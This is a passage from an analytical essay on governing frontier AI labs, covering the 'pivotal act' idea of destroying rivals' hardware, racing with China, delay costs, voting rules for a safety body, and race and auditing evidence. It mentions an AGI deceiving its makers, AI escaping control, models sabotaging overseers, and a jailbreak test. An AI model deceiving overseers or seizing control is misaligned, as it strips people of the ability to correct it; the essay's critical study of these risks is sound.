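3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, for example with drones carrying small devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse.

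Critch accepts the first two steps but amends them to say that the world, not just the leading group, decides whether other projects continue. This undermines the third step. A lab approaching AGI will have startling capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the other projects, so the lab doesn't need to attack anyone.

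Critch also thinks that even planning a pivotal act would do harm. The lab would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and they would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or even to trust one another. Staff who left would tell other labs about the plan, and those labs would fear for their own safety and take more risks to win. Once the team had a powerful weapon, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could intervene. The AGI that carried out the attack might also be deceiving its makers. Critch thinks that humanity should have some way to destroy the hardware of an AI that has escaped control, but that AI labs should not be the ones planning to build that capability.

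One reader replied that people favour pivotal acts because they don't expect to persuade the United Nations or anyone else, so telling them that the job belongs to humanity is no use. This disagreement is more about politics than logic, and the politics have shifted somewhat in Critch's favour since 2022. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, although Gan points out that it is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit speed. Critch suggests in a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that many people and institutions could together achieve the aim of a pivotal act. This would require more coordination, but nobody would have to take such an extreme risk. A safety body could be part of such a process.

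A group can perform a pivotal act only if it is far enough ahead to overpower the rest, whereas any company that others want to imitate can take part in a race to the top. So a lab that justifies its work by the race to the top can lose some of its lead to outside review and still pursue its strategy, unless it secretly hopes to perform a pivotal act. Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act view, and Amodei's denial is consistent with that.

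### Staying ahead of authoritarian states

Amodei's case for staying at the front also rests on competition between countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. Powerful AI could do this work instead, and would also give the leading country a military advantage. The paper puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that the United States could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in its chip export controls and preventing Chinese companies from copying its models.

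A lead could also help with safety. If Chinese and American labs were level, the paper argues, companies would feel more pressure to skip precautions and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they are weak evidence about which country's labs are more likely to lose control of an AI. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

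Anthropic says Chinese labs are close behind American ones partly because of *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, American progress speeds up Chinese progress, and slowing down in America would also slow China, which weakens the case for speed. The essay *America First* draws the same conclusion about open models from the rest of the world, though it relies on one researcher's rough estimate.

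A country can also give up part of its lead. If American labs were 12 months ahead and a safety body delayed them by four, they would still be eight months ahead. Amodei seems to accept this. According to Mowshowitz, the November essay notes that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The argument is that democracies should lead, and they would whether the leading company was Anthropic or another American one. If a democratic government imposed the same limits on all its labs, their relative positions would not change.

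Without a budget of this kind, fear of a rival could justify almost any risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable. But a democracy that wins the race and loses control of its AI has not protected anyone from authoritarian rule.

### Lives lost to delay

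In the September essay that first proposed pacing, Amodei describes a father who died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. He predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, every month of unnecessary delay will lead to deaths that could have been prevented.

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That makes 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8% of humanity. Suppose, very generously, that safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 62 million deaths, about the number expected from a 0.8% risk of extinction. So the delay would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths in that year, a reduction of 0.08 points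 would be enough.

Amodei's own expectations easily pass this test. The September essay argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. It also explains that Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had, and so would not have known what to do with the time.

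In Bostrom's calculations, which count only people alive today, the best course under many assumptions is similarly often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes after AGI is built because safety research should advance fastest then, when researchers can examine the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. In his models, it is best to launch at once if the risk is already low, and never to launch if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

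But a pause at that point would come just when each lab had most to gain from deploying. Bostrom also says that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A lab with two rivals close behind may want to act on them but be unable to. So even an argument that starts from the deaths caused by delay can require someone with the power to make all the labs wait.

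Häggström doubts that most people want this bargain. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find it absurd to be asked. This is a guess rather than a survey result, and someone with a terminal illness might well answer differently.

### Leaving as a signal

If a careful lab's value lies mostly in its influence on others, it might have more influence by closing. In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Dickens (2026) proposes that any one frontier company close and announce that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe. Governments would struggle to ignore such a warning from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals that say they would slow down if others did would see that one had. Dickens admits that this probably wouldn't lead to good regulation by itself, but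 thinks it has a better chance than racing ahead while doing some safety research on the side. Instead of closing, the company could spend all its remaining resources on safety research and international coordination.

The replaceability calculation treated the risk without the lab as fixed, but the signal sent by the lab's departure could change it. Suppose the departure alarmed governments into measures that reduced the risk from 20% to 18%. A lab that stayed and cut the risk to 16% could then add only 2 points through acceleration, instead of 4, before staying did more harm than leaving.

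Critics of the proposal expect people to see a company's announcement that it is closing as an excuse for losing the race. An unscrupulous competitor could even advertise that AI has become powerful enough to scare off a rival, while claiming to have a technique that makes it safe. Shareholders might block the closure, and other companies or the government might acquire the models and hire the staff. Dickens rejects the fear of being sued by investors as a reason to risk killing everyone.

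These objections are strongest against a sudden and complete closure. A company that stopped training more capable models but kept selling the ones it had would still have revenue and staff, and nobody could say it had merely run out of money. But it would gradually lose customers to its rivals, and perhaps its influence with those rivals. No frontier lab has tried either course, so both sides are guessing about how governments would react.

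Dickens also asks labs that say they would shut down under some conditions, but not yet, what those conditions are and how anyone could tell whether they would keep their word. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That commitment depends on Anthropic itself reaching this conclusion, and the company would lose nearly everything if it did.

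### Taking part and accepting limits

People in the industry disagree about whether to take part in AI development. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a grant-making organisation in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, despite believing that AI poses substantial existential risks. Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, urged others to resign too (Fortune, 2026). But a lab that decides to take part still has to decide whether to accept outside limits, and most of the arguments for taking part don't help with that decision.

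If others will build AI anyway, a lab has a reason to stay in business, but not to refuse inspection. If it hopes to lead by example, it could set a good one by accepting an outside body's rulings, and its recruits could tell the companies they turned down that it does so. Competition with China is a reason to keep the limits light enough to preserve a lead over it.

A lab that builds only because others do could promise to accept a body's rulings as soon as its main rivals do. The promise would not slow the lab down until they agreed, so a lab that refused to make it would need some other reason. Amodei has one for refusing to stop outright. The November essay calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because of AI's benefits. Amodei would therefore oppose a halt even if every rival agreed to it. The case then depends on a judgement about benefits and risks made on behalf of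 everyone, as well as on what competitors will do.

One reason for developers not to accept a collective body's limits is that the body may act too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. AI moves much faster. Amodei notes that within four years, models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading labs. The harm a slow body does depends on its rules. If labs need its permission to proceed, it delays their work, but if they may proceed until it stops them, dangerous work can continue before it acts.

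A safety body can also be wrong. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so that people refuse a later one that would have been useful. Paperwork might crowd out real safety work, or development might move to the military or to less scrupulous countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly when it ends. Members of a body may also serve their employers or governments, or use it to keep new competitors out.

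All this should make people careful about which body they create. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision with the lab, which can also be wrong and whose owners have a stake in the answer from the start. A mistaken release could also do far more harm than a mistaken delay. On the generous assumption about AI's benefits, a needless one-year delay leads to 62 million deaths, while a release that causes extinction kills 8 billion people. A body would have to impose about 130 such delays for every extinction it prevented before it lost more lives than it saved.

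Bostrom's most serious worry is that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, because the comparison changes if the delay never ends. The body could guard against this by letting each refusal lapse unless its members voted to renew it. But if renewal required consensus, a single member who wanted the lab to go ahead could end the refusal, however dangerous the others thought the model was.

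## Mathematical models of acting alone, by majority and by consensus

A lab and a safety body can both misjudge a project. How often they do depends partly on how many people judge it and on the rule that turns their judgements into a decision. Suppose five labs could each carry out the same project, such as releasing a new kind of model. All five want what is best for everybody, but each has a 10% chance of misjudging whether the project is harmful or beneficial, independently of the others.

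In this example, five labs independently judge a harmful project, and each has a 90% chance of judging it correctly. If any lab may act alone, the project is stopped only if all five are right, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The project therefore goes ahead 41% of the time. Under majority rule, it goes ahead only if at least three labs are wrong, and if proceeding requires consensus, only if all five are wrong.

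| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any lab may act) | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 92% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.001% | 59% |

### The unilateralist's curse

The high figure for labs acting alone is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive in a more general form. A project has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if it is harmful. Each of *N* actors sees *V*\* plus a random error, and acts if the sum is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the error is below *x*. An actor correctly rejects a harmful project when its error is below −*V*\*, which has probability *F*(−*V*\*). The probability that at least one of the *N* actors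 goes ahead is therefore

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ.

The probability that at least one actor goes ahead approaches 1 as *N* grows, unless no actor could ever make a large enough mistake. For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of thinking the project good. With five actors, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time.

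In this model, everyone is unselfish and no one's estimates are too high on average. The average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest tends to be above it, and when anyone may act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

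The curse also applies to vetoes. When all the labs have to agree, the one with the lowest estimate decides, and good projects fail too often (41% of the time with five labs). Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. So although the curse is a reason not to let each lab decide alone, it doesn't by itself justify requiring consensus.

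### Three ways to lift the curse

The paper proposes a *principle of conformity* for people who act for the common good and could each start or block a project alone. Each person should become less likely to do so, by just enough that, if everyone did the same, the group would no longer act or abstain too often. The paper describes three ways to achieve this.

One is *collective deliberation*, in which the actors share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This can reduce their errors. In *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the interests of AI systems, thorough checking cuts each group's error rate from 10% to 3%. For five labs, the same improvement would cut the chance that a harmful project goes ahead from 41% to 14%. But labs have commercial secrets, some information is dangerous to share, and people who have seen all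 the evidence can still disagree.

Another is *meta-rationality*, in which each actor adjusts its judgement to account for when its decision would matter. A lab's decision to act makes a difference only if the other four have decided against the project. If harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, the lab's own favourable judgement multiplies the odds that the project is beneficial by nine, and each of the four refusals divides them by nine, leaving odds of 729 to 1 that the project is harmful. A lab that understood this would hold back without consulting anyone. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations reliably in practice.

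In *moral deference*, actors keep their own opinions but let a group or institution decide. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the lab with the tallest chief executive could decide, a harmful project would go ahead 10% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues prefer relying on existing laws or a majority vote or, when the actors cannot communicate, on guessing how a majority would vote. In their five-actor example, majority voting does almost as well as knowing the project's true value.

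A binding safety body would be a form of moral deference, so it matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never became able to because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, such a vote would exclude everyone who refused to build frontier models because of the danger.

### When consensus is worth its cost

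Moving from majority rule to unanimity cuts the chance of approving a harmful project by 0.855 percentage points, but it also cuts the chance of approving a beneficial one by about 40 points. Let *H* be the harm a bad project does and *B* the good a beneficial one does. If the two are equally common, unanimity is better when

0.00855 × *H* > 0.40095 × *B*,

which means that the harm must be more than about 47 times the benefit.

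A five-member body can also choose a rule between majority and unanimity by requiring four approvals. This beats majority rule once the harm exceeds 9 times the benefit, and unanimity beats it only when the harm exceeds 729 times the benefit. Between those thresholds, the best rule is to block a project if two members object, but not if only one does.

Whether extinction is more than 47 times worse than losing a good project depends on how much is lost when the project is refused. If a refusal only delays the project by a year, extinction would take about 130 times as many lives as the delay, even if AI could have prevented every death in that year. At that ratio, unanimity does better than majority rule, but requiring four approvals does better than both.

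A permanent refusal would do much more harm than a year's delay. If people have 40 years left on average and the project would give them 20 more, extinction is only twice as bad as never going ahead, and majority rule is best. But if 10¹⁶ future people count as much as those alive now, extinction is over 100 million times worse than a year's delay. Even unanimous approval by the five labs would then be too little evidence to justify going ahead, because it multiplies the odds that a project is beneficial by only 59,049.

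The result also depends on how common harmful projects are. If only one project in ten is harmful, unanimity beats majority rule only when the harm from a bad project is more than about 422 times the benefit of a good one, because the veto then blocks many more good projects for each bad one. Arithmetic can determine which rule suits a given ratio of harm to benefit, but choosing the ratio is a moral judgement about whose lives count and how much.

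### When all the labs make the same mistake

These figures hold only if the labs' errors are independent. Real labs use similar methods and tests, so they may all overlook the same danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five labs make the same mistake, and that otherwise they judge independently as before.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
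| Any lab may act | 44% | 95% |
| Majority | 5.8% | 94% |
| Unanimity | 5.0% | 56% |

If labs can share an error, no rule can get the risk below 5%. Unanimity then removes only 14% of the risk that remains under majority rule, compared with 99.9% when errors are independent. The harm must still exceed about 47 times the benefit for unanimity to be better than majority rule, because a shared error affects both rules equally. Adding assessors who use different tests could help, because they would be less likely to share the mistake, but adding labs that rely on the same tests wouldn't.

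Shared failures also make agreement less convincing. *Too good to be true* (2016) considers witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up itself is flawed, and the suspect was initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty.

*When Consensus Acquits*, an undated working paper by Dewan, models a court that a powerful person may have captured, in which case it convicts unanimously whatever the truth. For the five labs, the equivalent could be a 5% chance that political pressure makes all of them approve a project regardless of the evidence. A 5–0 vote would then multiply the odds that the project is beneficial by only about 12, while a 4–1 vote would still multiply them by 729, because a dissent rules out capture. A consensus rule would therefore block a project approved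 4–1, despite the stronger evidence for it, and allow one approved 5–0.

Dewan uses the model to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. A safety body could take the milder step of asking a fresh team to review any unanimous approval, particularly if all the body's members had relied on evidence from the developer.

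### Members who don't vote on their own evidence

Members may also vote against their own evidence for honest reasons. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses jurors who consider when their vote will matter. Under unanimity, a member of the five-lab body changes the outcome only if the other four approve. If those four are voting on their own evidence, the odds are 729 to 1 that the project is beneficial, even when the fifth member's tests suggest it is harmful. That member should therefore approve even if the harm would be 100 times the benefit.

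But if everyone reasons this way, approval means less. In equilibrium, each member with a bad test result approves anyway about 7% of the time. A harmful project then goes ahead 0.012% of the time, which is 12 times as often as with honest voting but still rare. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that in other cases unanimity can produce many errors of both kinds, and that in large juries it can make convicting innocent people more likely. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found strategic voting in laboratory groups too.

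This result depends on how the members meet and vote. According to *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), honest voting can be in jurors' interest if they talk before voting, or if a split vote leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. A safety body could allow discussion and treat a split vote as a reason for more tests.

*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) shows that unanimity reliably leads very large groups to the right answer only if individual members can receive almost conclusive evidence against a proposal. In a large safety body, giving every member a veto would therefore work better if tests sometimes showed a model sabotaging its overseers than if the worst result a member ever saw was "inconclusive".

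Majority rule protects against members who gain from delay, and unanimity protects against members who gain from going ahead. If one of the five labs votes against every rival project, none of those projects pass under unanimity. Under majority rule, 95% of the beneficial ones still pass, and only 0.37% of the harmful ones do. If one lab always votes yes because it profits from the project, a harmful project passes 5.2% of the time under majority rule but only 0.01% of the time under unanimity. The same lab could have either incentive, depending on whose project is up for approval.

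A body could let members vote no without using a veto. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) cites an argument by Bouton and colleagues that majority rule with a veto power is better than unanimity when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose one option. But if all five labs would profit from a type of project, they might all judge it less well. If each then had a 30% chance of approving a harmful project, the project would pass 16% of the time under majority rule and 0.24% under unanimity.

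### Labs that ignore the body

A sixth lab that ignored the body and acted on its own judgement would largely undo these gains. If it also had a 10% chance of error, a harmful project would go ahead at least 10% of the time, whatever rule the other five used. With three such labs, the chance would be at least 27%. Persuading one such lab to join would therefore reduce the risk far more than moving from majority rule to unanimity, which would lower it by less than one percentage point.

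Bostrom and colleagues discuss five nations, four of which agree to obey a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth nation, because it would influence the others without giving up any freedom. Excluding it might also encourage nations to obey. A safety body could still listen to evidence from a lab that refused to obey its votes, without giving that lab a vote.

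### Labs that want to win

In the unilateralist's curse, everyone has the same goal, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams compete to build the first powerful AI. A team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and the team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

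Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of the *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra disaster risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The model gives these disaster risks when *μ* is 2:

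| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the risk because teams can tell when cutting safety would help them win. For example, a leader takes fewer precautions if it knows its rival is close behind. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. A strong team is then more likely to win, and strong teams do not need to cut safety.

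This suggests that a safety body could do harm by publishing how capable each lab is. But teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other over time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster monitoring can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

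*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that labs are less able to keep to a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a lab that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A safety body would therefore probably do more good by quickly reporting whether labs have slowed down than by ranking their models.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also shows that firms might slow down without an outside body, purely to protect their profits from a disaster. They race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other, and a body might help just by leading them to expect restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly identifies conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence is in a country's own interest.

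*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster hurts everyone. The players race however large the disaster would be, because holding back does not protect a lab from a disaster its rival causes. If the model is right, fear of extinction will not restrain a lab, but a penalty might, because it would fall only on the lab that broke the rules.

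### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle of conformity might not have improved history. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), said the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, adds other people who did good by defying those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The essay argues that dissenters already face punishment, lost funding and pressure to conform, so a further rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

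This objection challenges the assumption that actors go ahead whenever they think a project is good. Suppose that social pressure stops each of the five labs half the time when it would otherwise act. A harmful project then goes ahead 23% of the time instead of 41%, and a beneficial one still goes ahead 95% of the time. The curse is weaker, so there is less to gain from removing it. But this seems a poor description of frontier labs, whose investors and competitors push them to act.

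The examples also cast doubt on the assumption of a shared goal. Galileo and the Church disagreed about more than the evidence. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American record of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have approved. For AI, this is a reason to give the public seats on a safety body and to protect employees who disclose dangers.

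A commenter on the essay questions whether the members of a majority judge independently, since many people may take their opinion from one authority. If four of the five labs copied the fifth's judgement, a majority vote would be wrong 10% of the time instead of 0.86%. Members therefore need to form their own views before they defer to the group's decision.

History may also mislead because people remember successes better than failures. The 2013 paper also suggests that the many gambles on science may have been, in effect, a single bet that happened to pay off. Winning that bet is little evidence about the outcome of one that could end in extinction. Another commenter thinks acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't", while others reply that every age has thought its own technology uniquely dangerous.

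Some of the essay's examples even support a veto. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. He helped prevent an irreversible step, as a single objector can when a group needs consensus to proceed.

Acting alone is also useful when the result is a discovery that others can adopt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that if one state learned how to align AI and shared the method, others would probably use it. If each of five labs had an independent 10% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%. A safety body should therefore leave most safety research unrestricted and reserve its vetoes for steps that nobody could undo.

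## What experiments and statistical studies show about groups, auditors and industry programmes

Mathematical models assume that people respond to incentives in particular ways. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on students playing games for money, factories in India and American chemical companies. None of the participants were AI developers, so the results are better evidence about how incentives tend to work than about what any one developer would do.

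### Groups that face a shared loss

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that Milinski and colleagues devised in 2008 to test whether people will pay to prevent a disaster that would hit their whole group. Each of six players starts with €40 and puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the rest of their money. If it falls short, the players have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they have left, depending on the version.

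Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when failure carried a 90% chance of losing everything. A player who contributed a fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group reached the target. If nobody contributed, each player would end up with an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Compared with contributing the fair share, failure therefore left groups worse off on average at a 90% risk and better off at 10%.

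A lab whose chief executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% could not justify taking that risk with the same calculation, because the players were risking only their own money.

Groups do better when their members can state their intentions. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used a version of the game in which players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. Nine out of ten groups reached a known target of $120. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved results overall but had no effect on committed free riders, who leave others to contribute.

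### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In these games, the players knew exactly how much would keep them safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, left some groups unsure of the amount. They put 400 University of Magdeburg students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Players announced proposals and pledges before they bought.

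Twenty groups knew that they needed 150 chips, and 18 of them bought enough. The other two failed because a single player in each bought far fewer than promised. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. All 20 suffered the loss. Sixteen had bought fewer than 100 chips, so they would have lost whatever number the wheel picked. The other four had bought more but still faced an 80% to 93% chance of the loss.

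Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same harmful effect. When players knew the threshold but could lose anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss.

The payoffs explain why the threshold matters so much. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and a player expects the other nine to buy 15 each. Buying 15 leaves that player with €32.50, while buying none triggers the loss and leaves €22.75, so nobody gains by cheating.

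If the threshold is between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the chip's ordinary payment. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and benefits the buyer by only €0.20, but it benefits the group by €2. Each player therefore does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though each would end up with €30 if everyone bought all 20 chips, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

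Uncertainty about the threshold also made players less likely to keep their promises. Players who did not know the threshold pledged almost 16 chips each on average but bought about eight, and more than three-quarters bought fewer than they had pledged. When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged.

AI development resembles the game with the uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before its developers lose control of it, or how good their safeguards would have to be at that point. A lab can cut its safety work slightly and hope that the danger is further off. Agreeing that extinction would be terrible doesn't remove this temptation, just as knowing they could lose €15 didn't remove it for the students. If labs behave as the students did, they will show less restraint than they pledge.

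Better science could in principle make the threshold clearer. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much clearer it would have to be. They kept the average threshold at 150 chips but varied the range, and ran each version with ten groups.

| Possible thresholds, in chips | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
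| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

Real warnings tend to arrive after people have begun to act, so Hurlstone and colleagues introduced one halfway through their ten-round game. At the start, they told most groups that the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some of these groups later received a vague warning that it was between $84 and $156, and others a precise warning that it was between $108 and $132. If the threshold had been $120, the average in every version, 30% of groups without a warning would have contributed enough, compared with 40% after the vague warning, 70% after the precise one, and 90% of the groups that knew the threshold from the beginning.

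Each version had only ten groups, so the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance, but the difference between 30% and 90% is statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning contributed the $132, or $22 a player, that would have made them completely safe. No existing test of AI models locates the point of danger nearly as precisely as that warning did. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues note earlier evidence that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none, so vague warnings about AI may do some good.

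A safety body could set a clear limit of its own and penalise labs that exceed it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a similar approach for the climate, citing the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In their game, a player who expects everyone else to buy all 20 chips gains €8 by skipping the ten expensive ones. A fine of more than €8 would make buying them worthwhile where the threat of losing €15 did not, because a player who broke the agreement would be certain to pay the fine. The experiment didn't include such a fine, so this is a prediction from the payoffs. The prediction supports binding rules, whether a body adopts them by consensus or by majority.

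### Unanimity in the laboratory

Theoretical arguments conflict on whether groups should require unanimity, because members who vote strategically may go against their own evidence. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) with juries of three or six people. They had the juries decide by majority or unanimous vote, and let some juries deliberate first.

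When conviction required a unanimous vote, many jurors voted to convict even though their own evidence suggested that the defendant was innocent, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their theory, these juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than juries that decided by majority. For a safety body that needs consensus to proceed, convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to approving a harmful project, so this result favours consensus.

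Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. A plausible reason is that under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to save an innocent defendant. The same mistake would also free a guilty one, so the experiment does not show whether the extra protection for innocent defendants justifies the risk of freeing guilty ones.

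Members of a safety body would rarely know how reliable their evidence was. A typical jury experiment tells participants the probabilities, but Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld them in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* and still found strategic voting. More importantly, voters in these games all want the right verdict, but a representative of a rival lab might not. The experiments provide little evidence about how such a member would use a veto.

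### Who chooses the auditor

A safety body needs accurate reports about what labs are doing, whatever its voting rules. The best evidence on how to get such reports comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each factory chose and paid. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

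*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced largely worthless information. Independent teams repeated a sample of the measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

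The researchers worked with the state regulator to run a two-year trial on all 473 eligible plants around two cities. They left about half of the plants under the old rules and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
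- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully where the plant did not choose or pay it, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

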